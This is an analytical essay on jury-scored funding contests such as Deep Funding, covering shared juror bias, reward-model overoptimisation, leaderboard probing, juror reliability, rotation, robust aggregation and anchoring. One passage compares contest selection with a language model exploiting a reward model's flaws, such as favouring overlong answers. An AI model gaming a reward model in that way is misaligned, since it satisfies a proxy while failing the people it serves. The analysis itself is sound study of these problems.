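A bias shared by the jurors breaks the assumption of independence, because it consistently favours submissions that make the same mistake. In the earlier example, one item deserves twice as much credit as another, but jurors typically say four times. Suppose jurors exaggerate this much in all their verdicts, and the 100 submissions differ only in how much they exaggerate. The submissions' answers scatter around the correct ratio of 2, typically missing it by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. With enough verdicts to bring the jury's average close to 4, the submission nearest to 4 will win.

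Measured against the correct ratio, that winner has a squared error of (ln 2)², or 0.48, about three times the average submission's error of (ln 1.5)², or 0.16. If jurors typically said 2.5 instead of 4, the winner's error would be only 0.05, which is below the average. In this example, hard selection does worse than a random choice when the jurors' shared bias is larger than the competitors' typical error. Competitors who can foresee the bias, and who know that the scoring rule rewards them for including it, will move towards 4 before any selection takes place.

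Real submissions also differ in how much their makers know about the projects. Among a few submissions, most of the difference in scores probably comes from knowledge, so choosing the highest scorer improves the result. Among thousands, many of the top submissions may be equally knowledgeable, and the winner will be the one that also reproduces the jury's exaggeration most closely. As the number of submissions grows, the result could therefore improve and then worsen, as in the reward-model experiments.

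Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiment mainly to a different cause. As the language model's answers became more unusual, the reward model had to score answers unlike any in its training data. A reward model trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better and keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long. Gao and colleagues also describe a case where length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding words doesn't make an answer better. A contest has a similar weakness if its winning model gives credit for GitHub stars because useful projects tend to have many.

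### How far the comparison holds

Competitors predict verdicts about projects that already exist, whereas a language model writes the answers that the reward model will judge. A competitor can't invent a wallet to appeal to the jurors, so the failure on unfamiliar answers has less room to occur in the first stage. Odd submissions can still do well. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a team called Omniacs reports that a file accidentally cut short scored surprisingly well. The team then deliberately gave no credit to the last 30 or so of the 98 projects, and its error on the public leaderboard fell from 0.3626 to 0.3275. The team took this to mean that the jury penalises credit spread over minor projects. It could equally mean that the verdicts behind the public score hardly covered those projects.

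A jury can also answer more questions after the first scores are in. If the organisers of the 100-submission contest score the winner again on an equal number of new verdicts, its expected lead is 1.8 instead of 3.5, and they can estimate from the drop how much of the original lead was luck. If they instead score every submission on both sets together before choosing, the variance of the error halves and the winner's expected true lead rises from 1.8 to 2.0. The 2026 contest made some provision for this. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes new jury data arriving during the contest, with part of it added to the public leaderboard and the rest held back for the final score.

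Fresh feedback can help reward models too. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer covered a total distance d in k equal steps and trained a new reward model on new judgements after each one. If a and b stay the same, each step adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of the new judgements. It offsets the part of the loss that b describes, which comes mostly from unfamiliar answers, but not the losses already included in a, such as selection on noise. The calculation also assumes that the new judgements are correct. If the developer or organiser goes back to judges with the same bias as before, the new judgements will repeat that bias.

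Most of Deep Funding's designs also combine submissions, so that their separate errors partly cancel. Blending several sets of weights on a logarithmic scale was the only one of Gasquez's final adjustments in 2025 that improved his score. But a mixture chosen to fit the verdicts can reproduce a bias the jurors share, even if no single submission contains it. If one competitor answers 2 and another answers 8, an equal blend on the logarithmic scale gives 4, the same answer as the jurors who exaggerate. An organiser worried about selecting too hard could give equal shares to every submission that scores well, instead of looking for the mixture with the lowest error. This resembles the softer selection that helped modestly with robot actions. It would protect better against lucky submissions than against a bias common to all the leading ones.

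### Searching the leaderboard

A contest selects harder than its number of competitors suggests, because each competitor can try many versions and keep the one with the best public score. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the competitor Ash reports making more than 50 submissions in about a month before the organisers published any answers for the third part of the contest.

A competitor with enough attempts can recover the hidden answers without knowing anything about the projects. In the second part, each project had an originality between 0 and 1, and the score was the average absolute error. Suppose a competitor submits 0 for all 98 projects, then changes one project to 1. If the jury's answer for that project is v, its error changes from v to 1 − v, and the average changes by

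(1 − 2v) / 98

The competitor can solve this for v. One submission of all zeros, plus 98 that each change a single value, would reveal every answer behind the public score if the leaderboard showed enough decimal places. Omniacs used a looser version of this method, submitting uniform, alternating and random values and studying how the score changed. For a while, submitting 0.76 for every project put the team in first place.

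Perhaps surprisingly, large contests rarely suffer much from this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform where competitors train models to make predictions. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle uses a public part of the test examples for the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part for the final ranking. If competitors had tuned their models to accidents of the public part, their private scores should have been clearly worse than their public scores.

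In contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were close. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any difference due to overfitting was typically less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that competitors found it easier to make real progress than to overfit, and they question whether limiting the use of a test set makes results more reliable.

Most of the exceptions had test sets that were small or badly split into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues list outliers with 300, 418 and 500 test examples. They don't count all of these as overfitting, since chance can produce large differences between two small samples. An organiser who has to pay a winner should still worry about both overfitting and chance. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

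Deep Funding's 2025 trial had 407 comparisons for training and the public leaderboard. If a model agrees with individual jurors 72% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 0.45 percentage points on 10,000 independent verdicts and about 2.2 points on 407. The larger error could easily exceed the differences between the leading submissions. Large multipliers add variation that accuracy doesn't measure. Roelofs and colleagues studied only classification and leave open whether overfitting is worse in contests to predict quantities.

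Even 407 overstates the effective sample size, because the comparisons came from only 37 jurors and one person's verdicts tend to have something in common. One of the Kaggle outliers had about 4,000 test examples, all recordings of brain activity from seven people. The public score in the third part of the 2026 contest was based on three projects.

Organisers can make searching harder by limiting the number of scored submissions and rounding the scores. In the originality example, changing one project's answer moves the score by at most about 0.01, so rounding to two decimal places would hide most single changes. Competitors could still change many projects together and compare the results. Scoring against verdicts that nobody can query until submissions close would be safer, though it can't reveal a bias that all the jurors share. The Kaggle comparison has the same limit, since it only tests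 whether scores carry over from one set of labels to another, not whether the labels are right.

### When projects adapt to the winning model

Funded projects can do little to exploit a finished list of weights for a single round. If the organisers reuse the winning model in later rounds, projects can work towards its criteria. Deep Funding has taken a step in this direction by using its 2025 winning model to select candidates for 2026.

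This second stage is closer to reward-model training than the contest is, because the projects can change what the model judges. For Hardhat, a tool for developing Ethereum contracts, the language models had classed the testing library chai as a minor utility, although 161 files used it. Ash corrected this mistake by counting the files that import each dependency. The count was informative partly because nobody had been trying to influence it. A maintainer who knew that it determined funding could spread the same imports over more files, or split one library into several, without making the software more useful.

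A model that reads project descriptions may be swayed by their style. If it has the same bias toward familiar phrasing that *One Bias After Another* found in reward models, a project could gain credit by having a suitable language model rewrite its description. Projects might also respond in useful ways, by fixing bugs or writing better documentation to gain credit. The risk is greatest when the model rewards features that are easy to change and only loosely related to usefulness.

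Buterin has proposed a challenge procedure that lets people dispute answers they think are wrong and have humans examine them. This would direct the jury's limited time to the cases where the winning model may have failed. Each successful challenge could also supply a new verdict for training the next model, much as new judgements help a reward model.

Whether it deters manipulation depends on how likely a challenge is and how much a project loses when it fails to defend its weight. The 2026 round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 projects, so raising a weight from 1% to 2% would bring in an extra $3,500. If one such case in ten leads to a successful challenge, and the project only has to return the extra money, manipulation still pays $3,150 on average. The project would have to lose a further $31,500 when caught to cancel that expected gain. If half of the cases led to successful challenges,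 a further loss of $3,500 would be enough.

The other 97 projects have little reason to bring the challenge. Because the weights sum to 1, the inflated weight takes money from them, but only about $36 each on average. Organisers would probably have to reward successful challengers, and they might ask for a deposit to discourage frivolous disputes. They should also send a random sample of unchallenged weights to the jury. People will mostly challenge weights that hurt their own projects or look strange to them, so the disputed cases alone would misrepresent the model's overall accuracy.

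The people deciding a challenge also need to see something that the first jury didn't. A reviewer who inspects the code can tell if a project has copied its imports into many more files to gain weight. But if a project gained weight because every Ethereum developer knows its name, another group of Ethereum developers would probably find that weight reasonable.

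## Differences between jurors: measuring, rotating and weighting

When two jurors answer the same question, the organisers can estimate how far to trust each one. Deep Funding's trial gave few chances to do this. In Gasquez's analysis of the 2025 training data, 78.5% of the 321 different project pairs had a verdict from only one juror.

### How often jurors agreed

Four figures for agreement in the trial look inconsistent because they count different things.

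| Agreement | What counts as agreement | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Both jurors chose the same project | 60 pairs of major projects with exactly two votes |
| 89% | Both jurors chose the same project | 28 pairs of dependencies with exactly two votes |
| 60% | Two jurors chose the same project | About 650 comparisons |
| 58% | Every juror who saw the pair chose the same project | 69 pairs with two or more jurors, among 407 comparisons |

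The figures of 63% and 89% come from the same 611 votes, but the dependencies were probably easier to tell apart.

The 60% agreement rate corresponds to the 40% disagreement rate in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed on only 28% of the 88 pairs in the top two rows combined, so the 40% probably refers to major projects.

The 58% is lower than 63% because three jurors are less likely to be unanimous than two. Jurors made 155 comparisons of the 69 pairs. If no pair had more than three jurors, 52 pairs had two and 17 had three. When three jurors split, they split 2–1, so two of the three possible pairings of jurors disagree. If two jurors disagree 37% of the time, three jurors therefore split 1.5 times as often, or about 56% of the time, and agree about 44% of the time. Averaging 63% over the 52 pairs and 44% over the 17 gives 58%, so the training data show about the same level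 of agreement as the 60 pairs of major projects.

Jurors agreed less about the size of the differences. Gasquez found that jurors who chose the same project often gave very different multipliers. Some gave inconsistent multipliers, such as A at 3 times B, B at 2 times C, but A at only 2 times C. But no juror preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This is weak evidence of consistency, because a juror who sees 12 random pairs from 47 projects has only about a 1 in 59 chance of seeing all three pairs from at least one group of three. According to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Gasquez described the jurors' signal in 2026 as even sparser and weaker, and one version of his model gave more weight to their choices than to their multipliers.

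### From agreement to reliability

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each juror finds it with probability p, and that jurors make their mistakes independently. Two jurors agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

When jurors agree 63% of the time, as on major projects, each juror is right about 76% of the time. With 89% agreement, each is right 94% of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore match only about 76% of individual verdicts on major projects. The lower ceiling of 72% given earlier for the trial comes from the same calculation with 60% agreement.

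With only 60 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 51% to 75%, which puts each juror's reliability between 57% and 85%. If a model matches 80% of verdicts, organisers can't tell from these data whether that is suspiciously high.

A majority verdict from several jurors can be more accurate than a single juror's. If each juror is right 76% of the time, the majority of three is right 85% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. But with three jurors per pair, 120 verdicts cover only 40 pairs instead of 120.

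The calculation also assumes every pair is equally hard. At the other extreme, jurors might all know the answer to 26% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but each would be right only 63% of the time. If most jurors are right wherever they aren't guessing, their average reliability lies between 63% and 76%.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption. The equation has two solutions, so 63% agreement could mean that jurors are right 76% of the time or 24% of the time. In pairs where an obscure project deserves more credit than a famous one, two jurors who each have a 76% chance of picking the famous project will agree 63% of the time, exactly as they would if each had a 76% chance of being right. Similarly, 89% agreement would result from jurors who are right either 94% or 6% of the time. The 6% figure isn't credible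 for a whole list of dependencies, but it could hold for some part of the list where the jurors share a misconception.

### Asking the same juror twice

Two jurors may disagree because they have different lasting tendencies or because their answers are noisy. Organisers can tell these causes apart by asking the same juror some questions again once she has had time to forget her first answers.

It helps to measure ratios in doublings (base-2 logarithms). Half the average squared difference between a juror's two answers to the same question estimates the variance of the noise. Half the average squared difference between two jurors' answers estimates that variance plus the variance between jurors. If the average squared difference is 8 for the same juror and 10 for different jurors, the noise has a variance of 4 and the variance between jurors is 5 − 4 = 1.

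Part of that 1 may reflect views about that particular pair, such as one juror's dislike of one wallet. To find a general tendency, organisers would check whether she differs from the other jurors in the same direction on many pairs.

Gasquez's test of removing one juror at a time needs no repeated questions. Removing the extreme juror, who made 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 34%. Removing the next most influential juror, who made 23, changed them by about 5%, so the extreme juror had roughly eight times as much influence per comparison. The effect can spread to projects that the juror never judged, because each comparison ties two weights together and all the weights must sum to 1. Some projects, such as the programming library Alloy, connect large parts of the list, so a few comparisons involving them have an outsized effect.

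Removing jurors one at a time measures how much each one influences the weights, but not whether they were right. It can also miss a bias that several jurors share. If ten jurors write compilers and favour them, removing one leaves nine who shift the weights in the same direction. Organisers can look for shared biases by removing all jurors with the same occupation or employer at once.

### New jurors for the final score

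With rotation, the organisers recruit new jurors for the final score. They keep the new jurors' names secret until submissions close, and they exclude anyone whose earlier verdicts are public. Competitors then gain nothing from having studied the old jurors' quirks.

Geva and colleagues measured how much more accurate a model is when its training data includes other questions by the people who wrote its test questions. On one dataset, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower when the test questions came from writers who had written none of the training data. To check whether those writers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. On two of three datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty wasn't the main cause. On the third, which had 380 writers and about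 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed.

A jury contest should offer a smaller advantage. On the two datasets where accuracy rose, a tenth of a prolific writer's questions was about 36 to 190, while the median juror in the trial made 12 comparisons. Jurors also only answer questions, so a model can't recognise them by their writing style. But even a small advantage could matter, because the prize may depend on small differences between the leading models. An organiser can remove this advantage just by choosing different people.

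How much rotation improves the jury's average depends on how much of the error is specific to individual jurors. If each verdict is the considered ratio plus a shared bias, a juror's own tendency and noise, the expected squared error of the average is

error = (shared bias)² + (juror variance / number of jurors) + (noise variance / number of verdicts)

Suppose the organisers can collect 100 verdicts and want to know how much more credit famous projects deserve than obscure ones. The table uses the invented variances from the previous example (1 between jurors and 4 for noise) and assumes a shared bias that doubles every ratio in favour of the famous project.

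| | 5 jurors, 20 verdicts each | 50 jurors, 2 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias, squared | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Juror variance / number of jurors | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Noise variance / number of verdicts | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Expected squared error** | **1.24** | **1.06** |

If the jurors had no shared bias, using 50 of them for the same number of verdicts would cut the error by three quarters, from 0.24 to 0.06. With the shared bias, it cuts the error by only 15%, because extra jurors don't reduce that bias.

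Repeatedly rotating jurors within one community may even make their shared bias more useful to learn. Each new jury has different quirks, so knowing the last jury's quirks doesn't help a competitor, but knowing that Ethereum developers favour famous names helps every time. To reduce the shared bias, organisers have to recruit jurors from outside the community, though these jurors may also have different values.

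Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account, could be a juror in the 2026 round. One person can hold several names, so organisers who want to exclude former jurors need a private way to check who holds each one.

### Experienced jurors and new ones

Rotation replaces experienced jurors with new ones, and evidence from an online jury in China suggests that this can have a drawback. Taobao, an Alibaba shopping site, lets volunteers decide disputes between buyers and sellers by majority vote. In *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, Kwan, Yang and Zhang analysed more than 6.2 million votes on over 630,000 disputes from 2016 to 2018. About 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that buyers would side with one another.

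The system assigned cases to jurors almost at random, so the researchers could compare how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than those who were buyers to vote for the seller. The difference was larger in close cases, and it grew when jurors saw that recent decisions had gone against their side. Showing jurors the results of their cases to help them learn may therefore make them more partisan.

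Among jurors with no experience, the gap between buyers and sellers could reach 23 percentage points. By the median level of experience, it had shrunk by 95%, to about one point. The gap also shrank when the researchers followed the same jurors over time, so biased jurors quitting is not the only explanation.

The disputes had no known correct outcomes, so the study can't show whether experience makes jurors more accurate. Kwan and colleagues measured bias as a difference between buyers and sellers, and that difference would also vanish if experienced jurors had all learned to vote with the majority. The researchers think learning by doing and contact between the groups fit the data best. Either way, the comparison can't detect a bias that both groups share.

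Using simulations, Kwan and colleagues estimated that the in-group bias changed the outcome of at most 2% of cases, because most cases weren't close enough for it to matter. A Deep Funding jury has less protection of this kind, because even a small bias in a multiplier changes the weights and therefore how the money is divided.

Larger panels helped little. Raising the number of votes needed to win from 7 to 16 reduced the affected cases by 4% to 17% and could double the time each case took. The larger panels had to use more beginners, who were more biased. Sending the close cases to experienced jurors and the clear ones to beginners reduced the affected cases by 40% or more.

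A contest could have new jurors practise on questions that don't count and keep their answers private. The jurors would then have some experience but no public record for competitors to study. The organisers should be careful about telling new jurors how other people answered the practice questions, since that could teach them the old jury's habits.

### Limiting what one juror can do

Organisers who can't recruit more people can change how much each verdict counts. The Huber loss limits the effect of one extreme verdict, but a juror who gives 17 extreme verdicts has 17 times that effect. A simple alternative is to average each juror's verdicts before averaging over jurors, so that every juror counts equally. The six busiest of the trial's 37 jurors cast 28% of the verdicts, but under this rule they would have 16% of the weight.

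But equal shares give a juror with 2 comparisons as much influence as one with 23, although two noisy answers say much less about her views. With the variances used above, the most accurate average gives a juror with n verdicts a weight proportional to

n / (n + 4)

where 4 is the noise variance divided by the juror variance. A juror with 23 comparisons then counts about 2.6 times as much as one with 2.

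The same fraction applies when organisers try to estimate and subtract each juror's tendencies. In notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez suggests doing this with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into a strength for each item, and reward models use the same formula. The hierarchical version also estimates how each juror differs from the average juror, and shrinks that estimate towards zero when the juror has given few verdicts. If a juror seems to favour compilers, the model would count three quarters of the apparent lean as real after 12 relevant comparisons (12/16) and one third after 2 (2/6). Because the model compares each juror with the average, it can't detect a lean that all jurors share. It also can't distinguish a bias from a value, so subtracting a juror's lean may discard an opinion the juror would defend.

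*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies how to limit any one voter's influence when most voters judge only a few items. It requires that removing a voter never change any item's score by more than a chosen amount L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement, because if only one person has judged an item, both return that person's answer, however extreme.

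One of their solutions is a median with a built-in pull towards zero. It chooses the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ|

where the θs are the voters' answers. Applied to a single pairwise comparison, with L set to one doubling, it would treat the juror who said 999 (about ten doublings) as having said 2. If three jurors said 999, the result would be 8. It would take ten of them to bring the result up to 999.

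This protects well against a careless or dishonest juror, but it gives a small jury almost no influence. Zero doublings means equal credit, so on the 78.5% of pairs with only one juror, a verdict could move the result to 2 to 1 at most. If organisers made the formula pull towards AI-generated seed weights instead of equality, a single juror who noticed a serious mistake in those weights could correct it by at most a factor of two.

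Jurors also use the scale differently, and rescaling each juror's scores separately can distort the results even when the jurors agree. Suppose four items truly deserve scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One juror sees only the first three, and another sees only the last three. If the organisers stretch each juror's scores to run from 0 to 1 and average them, the four items get 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, but their true scores on that scale are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods that rescale each voter's scores in isolation can't reliably recover even a unanimous opinion. Their own algorithm compares voters on items that both have scored, so there is good reason to give all jurors a few questions in common.

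### When the outlier knows more

Giving less weight to unusual verdicts is risky when the unusual juror is the informed one. In the earlier example, four jurors say that a wallet deserves 8 times as much as a cryptography library, and the fifth, who knows that the wallet depends on the library, says it deserves half as much. Every method that gives jurors more weight when they agree with others will give the fifth juror the least. Gasquez similarly says that giving jurors a reputation for being close to the final result would favour averages.

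*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens when researchers filter out unreliable raters. It used two datasets in which every rater had answered every question and the original researchers had already identified the spammers, people who answered without doing the task properly. Spammers made up 19 of 123 raters in one dataset and 40 of 207 in the other. The paper then applied three standard filters that use only each rater's pattern of answers.

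The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the rest. They worked best when they removed less than 5% of the raters. When they removed more, every filter moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average. On a jury of 40, 5% is two people, and on a jury of 20 it is one.

The filters failed partly because they assumed that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In a jury contest, someone who always picks the more famous project and types "5" might agree with the other jurors more often than someone who has read the code. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect such ratings, adds that removing dissenters automatically raises the measured agreement, which can look like evidence of good data.

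Checks that don't depend on agreement are safer. Organisers can repeat a question, ask something with a known answer, or read the juror's reasons. Deep Funding's 2026 committee reads the reasons and accepts only comparisons with strong written rationales. The fifth juror would probably pass, since her reason is easy to verify. But committee members may find a rationale stronger when they already agree with its conclusion. They could check for this by comparing the rejected verdicts with the accepted ones. If the rejected verdicts favour obscure projects much more often, the committee may be filtering out a point of view.

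### Choosing whose verdicts count

Organisers can also decide in advance how much say each group of people should have. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system for this and tested it on judging how toxic comments are, a question people often disagree on. They trained a model on ratings from 17,280 people, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The model predicts how each person would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's past ratings and characteristics such as age and politics.

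The user then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each member's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median of these averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well when errors affect most or all jurors.

Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors that the dataset would have supplied by default and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

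In the wallet example, the organisers might reserve three of five seats for people who have read the wallet's code. If those three say ½ and the other two say 8, the average on the logarithmic scale is about 1.5. Without reserved seats, the jury might include only one code reader, and the average would be about 4.6. Reserved seats protect an informed minority because the organisers assign them before seeing anyone's answers. But the organisers have to decide that reading the code makes a person better informed about the wallet's value, and they should publish that decision before the contest opens. Choosing the jury after seeing how each possible jury would divide the money would let them choose who gets paid.

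A contest the size of Deep Funding could use reserved seats but probably not the predictive model, because the trial's training data had 37 jurors, some of whom had made only 2 comparisons. Picking jurors at random can also miss small groups. If 10% of potential jurors belong to a minority, 73% of questions with three randomly picked jurors will have nobody from that minority, as will 21% of questions with 15. *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a method for separating spam from real differences between groups, found in simulations that the method needed more answers per question to recover the opinion of a smaller minority.

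The organisers may not know which groups matter. Grouping Ethereum jurors by occupation seems natural but may not work, because compiler writers may disagree among themselves as much as with anyone else. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people by how often their answers agree instead of by who they are. This requires people to answer many of the same questions, and they can agree because they make the same mistake. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of disagreement over toxic comments, found that some polarisation doesn't correspond to any possible grouping of the raters. Some disagreement will therefore remain within every group, however carefully the organisers assign seats.

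### Finding enough jurors

All these methods work better with more jurors, and Deep Funding had trouble finding them. Niemerg's app opened to the public in December 2025, with publicity from Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation. After about three months it had roughly 50 logins, and about 20 people had completed all the questions. The trial had about 45 jurors, but it ran for much longer and relied on personal invitations.

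*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an organiser's update, reports about 500 evaluations from 50 evaluators, but the jury that compared projects may have been smaller. The update lists 200 comparisons between projects, which is the number 20 people would supply if each completed the 10 that the app asked for. Most of the other evaluations concerned dependencies, and Niemerg says almost all of those came from sessions in which the programme's leader met a maintainer in person or on a call.

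The app also asked for three judgements of originality, and each question took between 2 and 20 minutes. A juror therefore spent from half an hour to more than four hours, with no reward beyond recognition. If two in five people who log in still go on to finish, a final jury of 50 would require 125 logins. Paying jurors might help. The organisers set aside $25,000 for running the modelling contest, and the same amount would pay 50 jurors $500 each.

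Niemerg recommends requiring someone from each of the 98 projects to answer the questions as a condition of funding. At 10 comparisons each, this would produce 980 verdicts, more than the whole trial did, from people who know the software well. But competitors would know in advance roughly who the jurors were, and every juror would have an interest in the result. The organisers could bar maintainers from judging their own projects, though maintainers might still favour similar ones, as Taobao's sellers favoured other sellers.

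With only 20 new jurors, organisers would do best to let competitors train on the trial's published verdicts and save all the new jurors' verdicts for the final score. Under the variances assumed earlier, 20 jurors with 10 verdicts each leave an expected squared error of 0.07 on top of the shared bias. If the organisers publish the verdicts of half the new jurors during the contest and exclude those jurors from the final score, that error doubles to 0.14.

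## Effects of the question and the screen

Some errors that jurors share come from how organisers ask the question, and organisers can reduce these without recruiting more jurors. The inflated multipliers in the 2025 trial, which had a median of 5 compared with 1.8 in the reconciled weights, are a likely example. Jurors could enter anything from 1 to 1024, according to *deepfunding jury analysis*. This range allowed the multiplier of 999 that helped give Solidity about a quarter of the money. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg attributes the inflation partly to jurors having no reference point for a reasonable multiplier.

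### A jury that always answers 5

Suppose a jury says that A deserves 5 times as much as B, B deserves 5 times as much as C, and A deserves 5 times as much as C. The first two answers make A worth 25 times as much as C, so they conflict with the third. Write L for the logarithm of 5 and d for the logarithm of the fitted ratio between neighbours, which by symmetry is the same for both pairs. The total squared error is

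2(d − L)² + (2d − L)²

This is smallest when d is two thirds of L. Neighbours then differ by a factor of 5^(2/3), or about 2.9, and A gets about 8.5 times as much as C. Requiring consistency corrects part of the exaggeration between neighbours.

The effect is larger in a longer list. If jurors answer 5 for every pair among n items, adjacent items in the ranking differ by a factor of 5^(2/n). With 45 projects, that factor is about 1.07, and the median ratio over all pairs is about 2.7. Disagreement shrinks the ratios further. If each pair splits the jury 72 to 28, which matches the trial's 40% rate of disagreement, the average logarithm of the answers falls to 0.72 − 0.28, or 44%, of its former size, and the median ratio falls to about 1.6.

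So a jury whose members had no opinion about sizes and typed 5 every time would produce a wider gap than the trial's. The two medians are therefore not evidence that jurors tripled the true ratios, or that the multipliers contained any information beyond which project the juror chose.

A fit corrects exaggeration only when the exaggerated answers contradict one another. If jurors square every ratio, their answers remain consistent, so the fit doesn't reduce the exaggeration. The correction also needs comparisons that close a loop. If nobody had compared A with C, neighbours would have stayed a factor of 5 apart and A would have received 25 times as much as C. In the 2026 app, each juror picked ten projects and made ten comparisons. If those comparisons link all ten projects, nine make the links and only one can expose an inconsistency in that juror's answers.

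One competitor sets out the 2025 scoring rule in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Under that rule, if the jury that always says 5 splits 72 to 28 on a pair, the best prediction is 5^0.44, or about 2, whatever the two projects deserve. Before writing any code, a 2026 competitor in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* worked out a similar strategy of getting the order right and spreading the weights out enough.

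### Agreement on order, disagreement on size

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found the same weakness in punitive damages, which courts make wrongdoers pay on top of compensation. People largely agreed about how badly a company had behaved, but their dollar awards varied widely.

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the study in detail. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten cases in which an injured customer sued a firm. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish it on the same scale, and a third named an amount in dollars. For each of 28 versions of the cases, the researchers drew 12 answers at random and treated the median as a jury's verdict. They repeated this with new juries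 and measured the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What jurors gave | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Sunstein and colleagues call the dollar task "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference value, such as "call this noise a 5". Without one, two people who agree that one noise is 2.5 times as loud as another may rate the pair very differently, one giving 200 and 500 and the other 10 and 25.

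Asking for ratios removes that difference, which is a good argument for pairwise comparisons. Another difference remains because jurors still have to decide which multiplier means "much more". If one juror types 5 and another types 25, the second juror's differences are twice as large on the logarithmic scale.

The researchers got better dollar figures by converting punishment ratings to dollars, with a formula fitted to the whole sample, than by asking for dollars directly. In the median case, juries that named dollars directly missed the whole sample's median award by about 2.2 times as much as the converted ratings did. This comparison somewhat overstates the formula's advantage, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same answers. The formula also predicts the typical dollar award, so it would preserve any exaggeration that most people share.

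Reference points also reduce disagreement. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less once people knew what similar injuries had received. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) adds that people's ratings vary less when a scale has an upper limit and verbal descriptions along it. But whoever picks the reference point also influences which answer people converge on.

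The parallel with Deep Funding is only partial. The lawsuits ranged from near-blameless accidents to serious wrongdoing, so they were easy to rank, whereas jurors in Deep Funding's trial often disagreed about order as well. Sunstein and colleagues also accept that awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale. Erratic numbers therefore affect a contest that scores logarithms less than they affect a court, though the projects are still paid in dollars.

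### What jurors see first

In recent experiments, the order of two options affected people's choices, but not always in the same direction. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people who had worked with two AI agents tended to pick the first if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing, and the second if they filled it in afterwards. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people chose between a safe option and a risky one. Showing the risky option first led more people to choose it when the safe option was on the right of the screen, but made no significant difference when the safe option was on the left. To predict such effects, a competitor would need to know exactly how the screen presented the options. In the trial, the side on which a project appeared made little difference overall.

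Position is a bigger worry when a model does the judging. *Fragile preferences* found that language models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku tended to favour the first of two good options and the last of two poor ones. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. It scored 94.9% on a test that always put the preferred reply first. When the researchers tried each pair in both orders, the evaluator chose the first reply both times in 75.8% of pairs. An organiser who tests submitted programs on pairs could also make the mistake of always putting the preferred one first.

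Starting numbers are more dangerous than sides because a list of weights can reproduce the effect of a starting number. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports that people who first saw a low number gave a mean estimate of 14.9, compared with 64.4 for people who first saw a high one. On a second question, the effect was small and reversed, so anchors don't always work. But an anchor can influence people even when they know it is meaningless. In *Perceptual anchoring effects*, Garcia‐Marques and Fernandes (2023) asked people whether a proportion on a screen was higher or lower than "a randomly selected value", and people's own estimates then drifted towards that value. Asking for comparisons doesn't remove the risk, since *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* notes that researchers have found anchoring in comparative judgements as well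 as absolute ones.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), even pathology experts gave an AI system's figure nearly as much weight as their own first assessment. They moved towards the figure whether that made their answer better or worse, and its influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

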